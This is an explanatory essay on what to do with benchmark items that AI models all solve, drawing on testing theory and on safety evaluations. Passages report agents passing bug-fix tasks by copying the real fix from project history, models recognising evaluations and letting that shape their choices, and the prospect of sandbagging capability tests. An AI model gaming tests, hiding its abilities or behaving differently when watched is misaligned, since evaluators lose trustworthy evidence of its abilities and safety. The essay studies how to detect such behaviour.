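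Dsouza and colleagues tried target pass rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for the older model o4-mini on three kinds of task. With GPT-5 as the designer, o4-mini's pass rate missed the target by an average of 5.3 percentage points on the board problems, 9.0 on arithmetic and 13.2 on simulated airline customer service. If the target were 50%, an error of 13 points would give a pass rate of 37% or 63%, and either would still be useful for telling models apart.

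Their claim that this is two to four times better than the alternatives seems generous. A random search that reuses promising settings missed by 8.4, 13.1 and 21.3 points on the same three tasks, so its errors were only about 1.5 times as large as this method's. Each experiment had just three repeats, and the margins of error overlap heavily.

A larger limitation is that many subjects have no program that can generate problems with reliable answers. Where one exists, raising its difficulty settings does make the problems harder, but possibly only in a narrow way. A model that loses track of an object after 15 moves may be struggling with long calculations rather than with spatial reasoning.

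### Can designers keep up?

The rounds have sped up quickly in mathematics. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the sequence from grade-school problems in GSM8K to competition problems in MATH and the AIME, and then research problems in FrontierMath. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, while Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME as soon as it came out. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, although Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in between.

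Harder items also need more expensive writers. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that an item is most useful when its difficulty is close to the best models' ability, so replacing old items costs more as models improve. They also assume that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer people can write and check such items.

The evidence comes from over 1,000 professionals working through micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that harder work costs more per hour. It doesn't show that costs accelerate as models improve, because the data cover pay for tasks, not the full cost of producing useful benchmark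 items over time.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, and the engineer Tom Adamczewski discussed the case for pessimism, which is that some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars and take months to build. In Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, models must recreate an existing program that they can run but whose code they can't read. He had expected it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release.

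Both are nevertheless fairly optimistic. Adamczewski argues that better models make it more valuable to know what they can do, so people should be willing to pay more for benchmarks. More staff can write items in parallel, and AI speeds up the work. He guesses that AI doubles his speed, though he stresses how uncertain this is. Burnham suggests releasing a few of the hardest items first, to find out whether models can already solve them before spending months on the rest. He also points to GPQA, which lasted about two years because its designers paid several experts to review each question.

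Building benchmarks twice as fast would help, but designers would still have little time, because models can score above 80% on a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro within eight months. If a replacement takes six months to build, its designers have to start two months after the old benchmark appears. If AI halves the build time, they can wait five months and learn more about which tasks models still fail. Both schedules assume that models won't reach high scores faster on future benchmarks.

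Designers can also change the kind of task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares the old formula obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of its restrictions: that problems be text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts in a few hours. In a small test with images, top models found the right assembly step for a furniture part only about 40% of the time. Benchmarks could also use unsolved mathematical problems, if a computer can check proposed solutions. These new kinds of benchmarks, however, take more time and money to create.

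Designers can probably keep finding difficult tasks for some time, though with increasing effort. Checking the tasks is harder. Marro and colleagues describe a point at which people can no longer write challenging questions, verify the answers, or distinguish real difficulty from ambiguity, so repeated redesign loses its main safeguard.

Marro and colleagues propose an alternative in which models write questions and look for specific errors in each other's answers, such as a counterexample or a wrong algebraic step. Other models judge each alleged error, and people decide the disputed cases. They tested this on mathematics with eight models, and the scores correlated well with those from conventional benchmarks. The standard of proof is weaker, though, since an answer can count as correct just because no model found the mistake in it.

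## When does unanimous success still tell us something?

Designers write harder items mainly to rank the strongest models, and an item that all those models solve can't help rank them. But people also test models to find out whether they meet a standard, such as repairing a program without breaking it or refusing to help with a weapon. When every model passes such a test, the result can be strong evidence that they meet the standard.

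### Ranking people or checking a standard

Educational testing distinguishes between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests. A norm-referenced test compares test-takers with one another, like an entrance exam for a college with 100 places. A criterion-referenced test checks whether each person can do something specified in advance, like typing 50 words a minute. If everyone gets full marks, the entrance exam has failed to separate the applicants, but the typing test may have worked perfectly. Conversely, *Setting Standards* points out that picking the most able candidates doesn't guarantee that any of them is skilled.

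The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the second term in 1963, and its meaning has never been entirely settled. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, traces the confusion to Glaser's article, which stressed both an absolute standard of quality and a precise description of the behaviour tested. Later writers weighted these two ideas differently. Whether to keep an item depends on what the test is meant to find out, and the same items can serve both purposes.

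Suppose a model solves 20 randomly chosen tasks in a row, and a buyer wants to know whether it fails 2% of such tasks or 20%. Each success is 1.225 times as probable if the lower rate is true (0.98/0.80). Over 20 tasks, these ratios multiply to about 58, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If a second model also solves all 20, the buyer has equally strong evidence about that model, but the results don't show which of the two is better.

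### The dispute over variance

In 1969 James Popham and T. R. Husek argued that the usual item statistics were wrong for criterion-referenced tests. *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination* (Gordon, 1976) describes their case and the argument that followed. The disputed statistic was often D, the share of high scorers who answer an item correctly minus the share of low scorers who do. If everyone answers correctly, D is zero and the item looks worthless.

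Popham and Husek replied that an item on a criterion-referenced test might be very good even if everyone got it right. For example, a first-aid course might teach all its students how to stop heavy bleeding. An examiner who dropped the question on bleeding for having no variance would be removing it because the teaching had worked. After a few rounds of this, the exam would mostly cover what the course had failed to teach.

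Selecting items by their discrimination can distort a test's coverage. Gordon cites a 1974 study by Kwansa in which a mathematics test built this way left out some skills and greatly overrepresented others. A 1964 study by Cox found a similar imbalance among teaching objectives.

Charles Woodson objected in 1974 that people always differ in how much they know, so an item must have variance to provide useful information. The abstract of his paper, *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, claims more narrowly that an item may have no variance in a particular sample but must have some in the population the examiner designed the test for.

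Jason Millman and Popham replied the same year that if examiners choose or change items to make them discriminate between groups, "the defining character of criterion-referenced tests is destroyed". The score would no longer describe what a person can do, because the items would no longer represent the subject.

### Which population?

Much of this dispute disappears once both sides say which population the test is for. The bleeding question has no variance among people who have just finished the course, but it probably has plenty among everyone who might apply for a first-aid certificate. If the certificate is open to all of them, Woodson's argument gives no reason to drop the question, and Popham and Husek would keep it too.

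The same is true of AI models. The table gives made-up figures for one item, a simple repair to a program.

| Population | Share that solve the item | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Seven leading models | 100% | 0 |
| All the models a company might buy, including small, cheap ones | 60% | 0.24 |
| Versions of one model saved before and after training on code | 50% | 0.25 |

The item is useless for ranking the seven leading models, but it is useful to the company and very useful to a developer who wants to know what the training achieved.

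In educational testing, an item's discrimination depends heavily on whom the examiner wants to tell apart. Gordon describes a 1972 study by Helmstadter, who gave 59 statistics questions to 28 students. The discrimination index D had a correlation of only 0.47 with an index that compared results before and after teaching, although for 71% of the items, both would have led to the same decision about whether to keep the item. Gordon's own study used 240 true-false items and 60 multiple-choice ones, and added a third index that compared experts with novices. No two of the three indices shared more than 45% of their variance.

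Some disagreement remains about an item that nobody in the intended population would ever fail. Woodson seems right that the examiner would learn nothing about anyone by running it. Millman and Popham also seem right that removing it changes what the score means. An examiner can address both points by skipping the item but still counting it as correct, as in the earlier conversion of CritPt scores from 40 questions to all 70.

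It is hard to know that no model will fail an item. Woodson warns in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales* that item statistics depend heavily on who took the test. If seven current models all solve an item, that is decent evidence that similar models will too, but much weaker evidence about small models or future ones with different training.

### From 200 tasks to a whole domain

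Suppose a company draws 200 repairs at random from a list of 10,000 routine software repairs, and a model solves all 200 on its only attempt at each. Although these results have no variance, the company can use the zero-failure formula given earlier for repeated attempts to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model's failure rate on the whole list is below about 1.5%.

A perfect score on 200 benchmark items doesn't support the same conclusion, because nobody drew the items at random. Designers tend to choose tasks that are self-contained and easy to grade. Suppose a fifth of the company's repairs need information from several departments, so the designer leaves them out. If the model fails half of those and none of the others, its true failure rate is 10%, but it still scores 200 out of 200. Running each item ten times wouldn't reveal these failures, because it would only measure how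 reliable the model is on the 200 items included.

Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions, is a real example. According to *Section 3* of an online summary of the system card (safety and capability report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model solved 100% of the challenges it was given on a single attempt, though Anthropic tested only 35 of the 40 because of infrastructure constraints. If those 35 were a random sample of hacking tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 8.2%. But competition challenges have known solutions and a clear finish, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for attacks on real networks.

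Even if a benchmark's tasks were randomly sampled from a larger list, once the designer drops the solved ones, a model's score on the rest no longer estimates its success rate on the whole list.

Random sampling also supports a narrower conclusion than people often assume. In *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, Linn says it only lets us describe the share of the domain's items that the person would answer correctly under identical conditions. For a model, identical conditions would include the same tools, instructions and time limits. Linn adds that few domains had been fully specified and that these were mostly narrow, with arithmetic the main example. Programs that generate problems have since made such domains easier to create, but nobody can list every task in biology or software engineering.

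Linn mentions a useful check that Lee Cronbach proposed in 1971. Two teams each build a test independently from the same specification, and the examiner compares the results. If a model scored 100% on one team's version and 85% on the other's, the specification would be too loose to support claims about a domain. Benchmark designers could do this, though it would roughly double the cost of writing the items.

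### Regression tests

Programmers rerun old tests whenever they change software, because a change in one place can break something in another. These regression tests nearly always pass, but programmers run them to catch the rare failure.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends the same practice for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate, so that developers have something to improve. Once an agent passes nearly all of these tests, the tests can "graduate" to a regression suite that developers run continuously. A test with a 100% score can still detect regressions, but it can't show further improvement.

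Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* describes another source of items. After each incident in real use, the responsible team adds a permanent test for it to the suite, which runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's standing instructions. Such a test remains useful after every current model passes it, because a careless edit to the instructions could bring the fault back.

The size of the suite matters more than its difficulty. Suppose a change makes an agent fail a random 2% of the tasks it used to solve. A suite of 50 tasks would miss this 36% of the time, and a suite of 200 only 2% of the time. But larger suites also produce more false alarms. If an agent solves each of 200 tasks 99.5% of the time, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure with no change to the agent. Developers can rerun each failed task five times to check whether the agent has become worse at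 it. An agent that still solves the task 99.5% of the time will pass all five reruns about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% if its success rate has fallen to 50%.

A confirmed failure doesn't always mean the agent has got worse. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but its solution was better for the customer. Someone therefore has to read the attempt before deciding whether to fix the agent or the test.

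### Dangerous-capability tests

Developers also test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. The argument that a model is safe usually depends on it failing an easier task, one it could do if it were capable of the dangerous one. Once the model solves the easier task, that argument no longer works.

Success doesn't prove the model is dangerous, since causing real harm may take skills the test leaves out. But the developer needs some other reason to think the model is safe. In 2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticised OpenAI on this ground. Its o3 model was close to saturating one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. The post argues that these results seem to suggest dangerous abilities and certainly don't rule them out.

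By 2026 the same problem affected tests of whether models could automate research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

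Anthropic's next major model, Mythos Preview, beat the top human result on every task in the automated research suite, according to *Section 2* of the same online summary. The suite was "saturated" in the unusual sense that it could no longer show that a model was less capable than a human expert, though it could still rank models. On one task, which involved writing a compiler, Mythos Preview passed only 77.2% of the tests, compared with 65.8% for Opus 4.6. On another, it made a program run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times.

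In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model made some mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, but METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement also drew on trends from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

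In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 primarily from past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented these with a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task and on another questionnaire and interview. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

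These other kinds of evidence have some value. Anthropic's staff see the model do real work over many weeks, which no short test can reproduce. But outsiders can't easily check a questionnaire, and the company that answers it has an interest in the result. A failed task was better evidence in that respect because anyone could rerun it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports similar difficulties in other areas.

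| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Mark set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |

Mythos 5.1 passed the first two marks and missed the third. The miss is not very reassuring, because Anthropic doubts that the DNA test reliably predicts what would work in a laboratory and plans to drop it. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and applied safeguards on that assumption.

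Failures still support the argument that the model falls short of a higher threshold, replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's reviewers found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert in these exercises has yet rated a model equal to a world-leading specialist.

The same system card describes a test in which models run online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. But the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive, which seems the right way to read a pass on an easy test.

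Harder tests can restore the argument for a while. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several new tests of hacking skill, including one that the testing lab Irregular released in late June. It also cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests designed to stay difficult for years now reach their ceiling within months.

### Tests of safe behaviour

A perfect score is the goal in tests of safe behaviour. If every model refuses to explain how to poison a water supply, the developer has no reason to replace the request with a version reworded until one of them agrees. The original request is still useful for testing whether future models refuse, as they all should.

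Future models may fail items that current models all solve. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessors on most of Anthropic's tests, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A developer that had removed the requests earlier models handled well might have missed some of this decline.

A full pass can also mean very little. The requests may be too crude, since real attackers disguise what they want and keep trying. Anthropic (2026) added new, harder tests of its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the requests are realistic, a model that refuses all of 1,000 randomly drawn harmful requests could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million such requests.

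A model can also get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests by refusing everything, so the set needs harmless requests on similar subjects beside it. Anthropic had a similar problem when testing whether Claude searched the web at the right times. It needed both questions that called for a search and questions that didn't, because testing only the first kind would reward a model that always searched.

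A more serious problem is that the model may recognise the test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

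Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the tests it didn't recognise are evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognised no tests, the upper limit on its failure rate in those situations is roughly 0.3%. The limit rises to 0.6% if it recognised half the tests, and to 5.8% if it recognised 95%. If it recognised all of them, the perfect score sets no limit. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit unless the model recognises all of them, in which case the designer needs tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

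### Tests that are easy on purpose

Clinical psychologists use items that nearly everyone passes to check whether someone is trying on a memory test. Some people don't try, perhaps because a diagnosis would bring them compensation. These checks, called performance validity tests, look harder than they are. In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person looks at 50 simple drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. Most people with genuine memory problems still do well, so a score below 45 on the second trial suggests that someone may not be trying.

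Failure is informative because it is rare among people who try. Suppose 2% of them fail, compared with 50% of those who are faking. Someone who is faking is then 25 times as likely to fail and about half as likely to pass. If one person in ten is faking, a failure raises the probability that a person is faking from 10% to about 74%. That justifies a closer look but isn't proof, because someone with severe dementia might also fail.

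Very low scores are harder to explain by poor memory. A person who remembered nothing and guessed would get about 25 of the 50 pairs right, and would have a 3% chance of getting 18 or fewer. A score well below 18 suggests the person knew many of the answers and avoided them.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would undermine any safety argument that depends on the model failing a test. A designer could apply the psychologists' idea by adding easy items to a dangerous-capability test, on the same subject, that every comparable model solves. If a strong model fails several of them, its low score on the hard items no longer shows that it lacks the ability.

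A model can score below its ability without a hidden plan to do so. Refusals tended to lower scores in Anthropic's biology tests, so the company took several of its results for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Easy items could help reveal such problems, as well as broken software, but they wouldn't show which had caused a failure.

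Passing the easy items would be much weaker evidence of honest effort. The psychologists' method relies on people misjudging how hard the task is, and a capable model may judge difficulty well enough to fail only the hard items. The best items for this purpose would therefore look hard but be reliably easy for strong models. Benchmarks that drop solved items regularly produce such items. For example, the 30 CritPt questions that seven models solved on every attempt are research-level physics.

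## What can be learned from how models solve the items they all get right?

Even when every model solves an item, their solutions usually differ. One model may repair a program in four steps, while another takes sixty and undoes its own work twice. A benchmark that records only the pass discards the time and cost of the solution, as well as the transcript, which contains the model's visible reasoning, messages and tool calls. The earlier argument that an item every model solves can't rank the panel applies only to pass marks.

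*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where a pass hides something important. Some agents passed a bug-fixing task by finding the real fix in the project's later history. The paper also cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that project maintainers would not accept about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. So transcripts clearly show differences in quality, but it is less obvious that they can show which model is more capable.

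### Predicting ability from correct solutions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this by simulating saturation with past models. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. To predict the abilities of eight models from early 2026, for example, they used models from late 2025 as references. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it on their first attempt. To measure each model's ability, the researchers fitted an IRT model to the results on the remaining, harder items. They then tried to predict these measured abilities.

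The prediction methods used up to 100 saturated items in each of four domains: science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They had access only to transcripts of correct solutions, so they couldn't use a model's failures as a clue. The researchers compared four methods:

- Transcript features are simple counts, such as the length of the text, the number of tool calls and how often the model hedges or corrects itself.
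- Embeddings turn the whole transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content.
- In absolute scoring, a judge model reads one solution and rates the ability of the model behind it from 1 to 10.
- In pairwise judging, a judge model reads two correct solutions to the same item and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model.

The baseline gives every new model the average ability of the reference models, as if their scores on the saturated items were all the same.

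Pairwise judging needs an extra step to turn the judge's choices into an ability estimate. If the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in $w$ of $n$ comparisons, the smoothed log odds are

$$\ell = \log\frac{w+1}{n-w+1}$$

Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how much $\ell$ rises per unit of difference in ability. If that slope is $k$, the new model's estimated ability is the reference model's ability plus $\ell/k$. For example, if the new model wins 70 out of 100 comparisons, $\ell = 0.83$, and with a slope of 0.8 its estimated ability is about one unit above the reference model's. The final estimate averages over all reference models and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where the judge's choices tracked ability closely.

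The table shows the mean squared error for the 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Transcript features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
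| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the error from 1.17 units of ability to 0.51, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item with discrimination 1, overestimating its ability by 0.51 units would put that chance at 62%, and overestimating it by 1.17 would put it at 76%.

The main significance test also penalises confident errors. On that test, only pairwise judging beat the baseline across the four domains combined, and its advantage within individual domains was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. On squared error alone, embeddings and absolute scoring also significantly beat the baseline, but by a much smaller margin.

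### Spotting a stronger generation or ranking close rivals

Much of the baseline's error comes from newer models being better as a group. The coding models from early 2026 were about one unit more able, on average, than those from late 2025, and the baseline does not account for this at all. A method could therefore beat it easily by adjusting for this average difference, even if it could not predict which of the new models were stronger.

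The published ability estimates allow a rough check of pairwise judging. Among the eight coding models from early 2026, ability had a standard deviation of about 0.33, and the judge's typical error was also about 0.33. Assigning the group's average to all eight would have been about as accurate. The late-2025 models varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.79 and a typical error of 0.41, so the judge must have separated some of them. The judge could still have ranked the early-2026 models correctly if it misjudged all eight in the same direction.

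The study is therefore good evidence that correct solutions can reveal a stronger generation of models, but weaker evidence that they can rank models of similar ability. Designers who drop solved items usually want to rank such models.

### Where the information lies

The researchers removed parts of each transcript to see which parts pairwise judging depended on. In coding and mathematics, no single third of the transcript was necessary. In cybersecurity, removing the last third raised the squared error by 0.43, and only the last third beat the baseline by itself.

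Removing a whole type of content often did more damage. The next table gives the squared error from these tests, which used 40 items per domain instead of 100.

| Domain | Complete transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | none to remove |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | none to remove |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

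The increase in mathematics was not statistically significant. Tool calls and their outputs make up about half of the text in both coding and cybersecurity, but removing them worsened the results only in cybersecurity.

The dependence on reasoning is a practical problem because many leading developers hide their models' reasoning. In science, pairwise judging without reasoning had a larger error than the baseline's 0.65. It still worked in coding, where it beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with every model's reasoning hidden. The researchers didn't run this test in the other three domains.

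### When the judges fail

Pairwise judging was much less reliable in earlier periods. It did not improve on the baseline in four of ten mathematics and science tests spanning early 2024 to early 2026.

The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the data. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. An underestimate of 2.5 units would lower the predicted success rate on an item with discrimination 1 from 90% to 42%. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for the reasoning models to 3.37, so the unfamiliar reasoning was probably only part of the problem.

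Transcript features did far worse, with a mean squared error of 578 in mathematics. A formula fitted to the older models' transcripts probably gave absurd results when applied to much longer ones.

These failures are worrying for safety testing because the judges missed a large jump in ability just when a new kind of model arrived. Old reference models cause similar problems. In science, the error for the early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from late 2025 but 10.39 with references from 2023.

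One worked example also suggests that judges can be right for poor reasons. Two models correctly answered a physics question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. The judge preferred the stronger model's solution, whichever order it read them in, because that solution included a derivation. But the derivation wrongly gave the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1, and the judge didn't flag the error. In absolute scoring, the same judge gave both 6 out of 10.

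Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can competently judge a long task it couldn't reliably do itself, because looking for a particular behaviour in a transcript is easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right for specific questions, like whether an agent copied a fix. "Which model is more capable?" is vaguer, and a judge may answer it by rewarding whatever looks thorough. Developers could exploit this by training models to write solutions that look more impressive. Reading more items doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate. In mathematics in early 2026, the error grew as the judge compared more solutions, which suggests a consistent bias rather than random error.

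### Items that every model really does solve

The main results use a loose definition of saturation. The three strongest reference models solved every item, but weaker reference models and some of the new models failed a few. Ordinary scores on those items would therefore have provided some information about ability, but the baseline ignores those scores, which makes the fivefold improvement look more impressive than it is.

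The researchers also tried stricter definitions. Under the strictest, every reference and new model in a period had to solve the item, though each had only one attempt. The table shows the squared error of pairwise judging divided by that of the baseline, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Domain | Items under the loose definition | Items under the strictest | Error share, loose | Error share, strictest |
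|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 200 | 140 | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 102 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 159 | 52 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 149 | 94 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| All four | 708 | 388 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

On items that every model solved, pairwise judging roughly halved the baseline's squared error overall. It still did well in coding and cybersecurity, but it was little better than the baseline in mathematics and slightly worse in science.

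Part of the decline comes from the test itself. Moving items into the harder set changes the measured abilities and brings the new models closer to the references, which makes the baseline more accurate. But the stricter definition also removes the items on which weak and strong solutions probably differ most. Two correct answers to a short science question can't differ much, whereas two agents can repair the same program in very different ways.

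Judging is fairly cheap. Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. In coding and cybersecurity, judging a tenth of the items cost about $6 and was enough to beat the baseline.

### Cost, time and length

Cost and speed matter to users even if they reveal nothing about ability. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks on which the best models now score above 90%. Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long per task.

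Items that all the models solve are especially useful for comparing efficiency. *M-Plan* (2026), which tests planning methods for agents, warns that a weaker agent can appear more efficient because it succeeds only on the easier, shorter tasks. Suppose agent A solves ten easy tasks in 10 steps each and ten hard ones in 40 steps each, while agent B solves only the easy ones, in 15 steps each. A averages 25 steps per solved task and B averages 15, even though A takes fewer steps on every task they both solve. Comparing step counts only on items that all the models solve avoids this mistake.

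As evidence of ability, however, time can be badly misleading, as Aggarwal and colleagues' results on OSWorld and its harder successor show.

| Model and reasoning setting | OSWorld score | OSWorld time per task | OSWorld 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 seconds | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 seconds | 59.9% |

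The first two have the same score and time on the easier benchmark, but one scores more than twice as high as the other on the harder benchmark. The slower Gemini setting is also much better than the faster one on hard tasks, though on OSWorld the extra time seems to bring no benefit. Time also depends on the software around the model. When the researchers allowed GPT-6 Astra only one action per response, its OSWorld score stayed at 91.6% but its time rose to 183 seconds.

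The length of a model's reasoning is also hard to interpret, though it can help measure ability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted a method that examiners use to combine students' answers with their response times, replacing time with reasoning length. Across 138 combinations of open models and prompts on competition mathematics, longer reasoning went with higher ability, and some items that barely separated the models by accuracy separated them well by length. Adding length reduced the average prediction error on unseen questions from 0.269 to 0.183.

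Their formula also shows how much length could add when every model solves every item. If $\rho$ is the correlation between ability and speed, and $I_j$ is the Fisher information from item $j$, the precision of an ability estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} + \sum_j I_j$$

For very easy items, the second term is close to zero. With $\rho = -0.8$, the value used in the paper's simulations, the first term is 2.8, compared with 1 if length were irrelevant. The standard deviation of the estimate then falls from 1 to 0.6. Running more solved items can't reduce it much further, because length only measures one general habit of the model.

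That habit can also be misleading. On the 2025 AIME problems, Xu and colleagues' method ranked one Qwen model above another, even though the other had solved one more problem and used shorter reasoning. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite relationship between length and ability in the Qwen3.5 family. The smallest model tested averaged 116,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and scored 21.5%, while the largest averaged 26,200 and scored 67.5%. In *ThermoQA* (2026), a thermodynamics benchmark, the correlation between tokens and accuracy across models was only 0.07 on the easiest questions and 0.29 on the hardest. A designer therefore can't assume that either long or short solutions indicate a better model.

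Different measures of effort can also rank models differently. In Du and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for about the same accuracy, but its output cost half as much because its price per token was far lower. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting the dollar cost per attempt and per verified success, along with the prices used.

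### What this does to the case for deleting items

Dropping unanimously solved items from a pass-or-fail ranking still makes sense, since their transcripts don't change the marks. But running some of them may still be worth the money. The case is strongest in coding and cybersecurity, where pairwise judging cut the squared error by 60% to 80% even on items that every model solved. For short science questions, current methods recover so little from the transcripts that deleting the ones every model solves loses almost no information.

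Transcript judging isn't reliable enough to replace harder items. Designers could still use it to spot when a new model is stronger than its tied score suggests, but finding no difference wouldn't show that the models are equally strong. Cost comparisons are a more immediate reason to keep a sample of solved items. Without those items, each model's average cost per success comes from a different mixture of tasks, and the weakest model may look the most efficient.

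## What should be kept of the items that are removed?

A designer can take items out of the score and still keep them in an archive, along with their graders and the results of past attempts. Storing old items costs little, but keeping them usable takes work, and they lose much of their value if they leak into training data.

### What an archive is for

The most obvious use for removed items is comparing models over time. Until November 2026, the website Globaia used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for a chart of AI progress since 2023. Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for version 5 of the index, so the chart could no longer show the earlier years, and Globaia switched to an index from Epoch AI.

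Retired items can also distinguish weaker models from one another, since these models often fail nearly everything on the newest tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%, or fewer than seven of the 70 tasks. Someone choosing between two of these models would probably learn more from an older benchmark.

Besides supplying regression tests, an archive lets a designer correct old scores after finding a defect. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading SciCode programs from 60 seconds to 300 because some correct programs had failed for running too slowly, and then regraded the benchmark. It also corrected the answer keys for 16 of AA-LCR's 100 questions. Corrections like these take little work if the designer has saved the models' answers. If the archive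 holds only passes and failures, every model has to attempt the items again, and some older models may no longer be available.

### Keeping old items usable

Old items can stop working even if nobody changes them. Artificial Analysis had to leave a few tasks out of Terminal-Bench Hard because they depended on outside software that caused problems. It also had to replace the model that graded AA-Omniscience after the model's developer deprecated it. A new grader may mark the same answer differently, which makes old and new scores harder to compare. In τ²-Bench Telecom, a second model plays the customer, and Artificial Analysis chose an open-weight one partly so that the same version would remain available.

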